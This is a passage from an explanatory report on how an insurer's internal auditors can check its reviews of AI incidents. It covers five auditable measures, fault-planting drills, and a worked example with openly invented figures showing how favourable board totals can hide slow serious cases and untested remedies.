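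There is little direct evidence on reviews of AI incidents. No published study appears to have had separate teams investigate the same AI incident and compare their findings, or to have followed a large set of remedies to see whether the faults returned. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers of general-purpose models would be asked for root cause analysis under a draft EU code, but that the EU had not explained how to do it. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI, unlike established high-risk fields, has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses.

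The hospital results are therefore a warning for the insurer, but they can't predict its error rate. Unlike a doctor reading a dead patient's notes, the insurer's researcher can run the same claim a thousand times with one thing changed. This should make findings about the cause more reliable, but it won't help much with deciding whether a manager acted reasonably.

### Measures an auditor can check

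The insurer's internal auditors, who report to the board, can calculate five measures from case records and a few repeated reviews. If the insurer hires an outside auditor instead, the managers under review shouldn't choose or pay that person, given the results of the Gujarat experiment.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to decision | Hours until someone decides whether to pause, and days until the case closes, by severity | Many quick minor cases can hide slow serious ones |
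| Remedies completed and tested | The share carried out, and the share that someone then tested on fresh cases | A reminder email counts as a completed remedy |
| Repeat incidents | The share of cases with the same fault as an earlier, closed case | Staff may open each repeat as a new and unrelated case |
| Recorded dissent | The share of cases with a written disagreement in the file | None at all may mean agreement or fear |
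| Findings overturned on re-review | The share of sampled cases in which a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first finding, reaches a different one | Two careful reviewers can disagree |

The insurer needs to define a repeat before counting repeats. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since a recurring failure could count as one incident or many. A workable rule is to count a case as a repeat if the remedy for an earlier case should have prevented it.

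There is no correct level of dissent, and setting a target would only produce token objections. But if 40 serious cases in a row contain no dissent, an auditor should ask the researcher and the clerks privately whether they ever disagreed.

The number of reports is even harder to interpret. In 1996 Amy Edmondson found that, among nursing teams in two hospitals, the better-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to talk about mistakes. A fall in reports at the insurer could therefore mean that there are fewer faults or that staff are less willing to report them. The insurer can find out more by searching the stored summaries for faults that nobody reported.

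From 2028, Illinois SB 315 will require annual audits of the AI developers it covers. These audits could give outsiders regular evidence about how developers handle failures, depending on what the auditors test. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its written procedure in every case without checking whether any of its findings were right. Auditors would learn more by repeating a sample of investigations and checking whether the remedies still work. A yearly audit will also be slow to catch a process that starts failing soon after the last one, so the insurer should calculate its own measures every quarter.

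### Drills with planted faults

In a real case, an auditor can rarely be certain what the right answer was. A drill avoids this problem because whoever created the fault knows the cause. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security screeners examine.

The insurer can run two kinds of drill. To test detection, an auditor plants recommendations in the summaries of fictitious claims, as in the earlier check on clerks' reading, and records how long the reports take. To test investigation, the IT manager changes one setting in a separate copy of the assistant, and the review lead, who isn't told what changed, has to find it. This drill also tests whether the logs are usable and whether the vendor's technical contact replies within one working day, as the proposed contract requires.

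One person must keep a list of the fictitious claims and remove them afterwards, so that no planted refusal or payment enters the real accounts. Clerks may also resent a secret test, particularly when the insurer has just promised not to blame them. The insurer should tell them that tests happen, without giving dates, and publish results only for whole teams.

Small drills give only rough estimates. If clerks report 12 of 20 planted faults, the observed detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The insurer also learns only about faults that someone thought to plant, so good drill results are weaker evidence than bad ones.

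### A year of good totals

Suppose the insurer now uses several AI systems and reviews 120 cases in a year. The risk function gives the board a one-page summary, and internal audit then looks at the records behind it. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Total that the board sees | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed within 30 days | 114 of 120 (95%) | All 108 minor cases, but only 6 of 12 serious ones |
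| Median time from report to a decision on pausing | 3 hours | 4 working days for serious cases |
| Remedies completed | 162 of 180 (90%) | 147 of 150 reminders and training sessions, but only 15 of 30 changes to a system |
| Completed remedies that someone tested | No figure | 9 of 162 (6%) |
| Repeat incidents | No figure | 30 of 120 cases (25%) |
| Cases with recorded dissent | 2 of 120 | Both dissents came from one researcher, who has since stopped writing them |
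| Findings overturned | None on appeal | On re-review, 5 of 12 serious cases and 2 of a random 24 minor ones |
| Planted faults reported | No figure | 12 of 20 |

The totals are accurate, but they would have looked good almost however badly the reviews had worked. Minor cases make up 90% of the total, so the insurer would have closed 90% of its cases on time even if it had missed the deadline in every serious one. Reminders are quick to send, so they raise the completion rate while half the changes to the systems remain undone. Repeat cases also improve the summary, because staff recognise the fault, send another reminder and close the case within a day.

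Second reviewers aren't automatically right, and the hospital studies suggest that some disagreement is normal, so the auditor gives the five serious cases with overturned findings to a third reviewer who hasn't seen either finding. Suppose the third reviewer agrees with the second in four cases, and in three of those the first reviewer had accepted a handful of clean reruns from the vendor as proof that the fault was gone. The insurer can correct this weakness by requiring every finding to state the number of runs.

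The board's risk committee should order the insurer to reopen those four cases and finish the 15 outstanding changes to its systems. It should also ask for separate figures on serious cases, and require staff to keep a case open until someone has tested the remedy on new work. If the problem recurs, staff should reopen the original case instead of starting a new one. These changes will probably reduce the share of cases closed on time next year, and the committee should tell the risk function in advance that it won't treat the fall as a failure.
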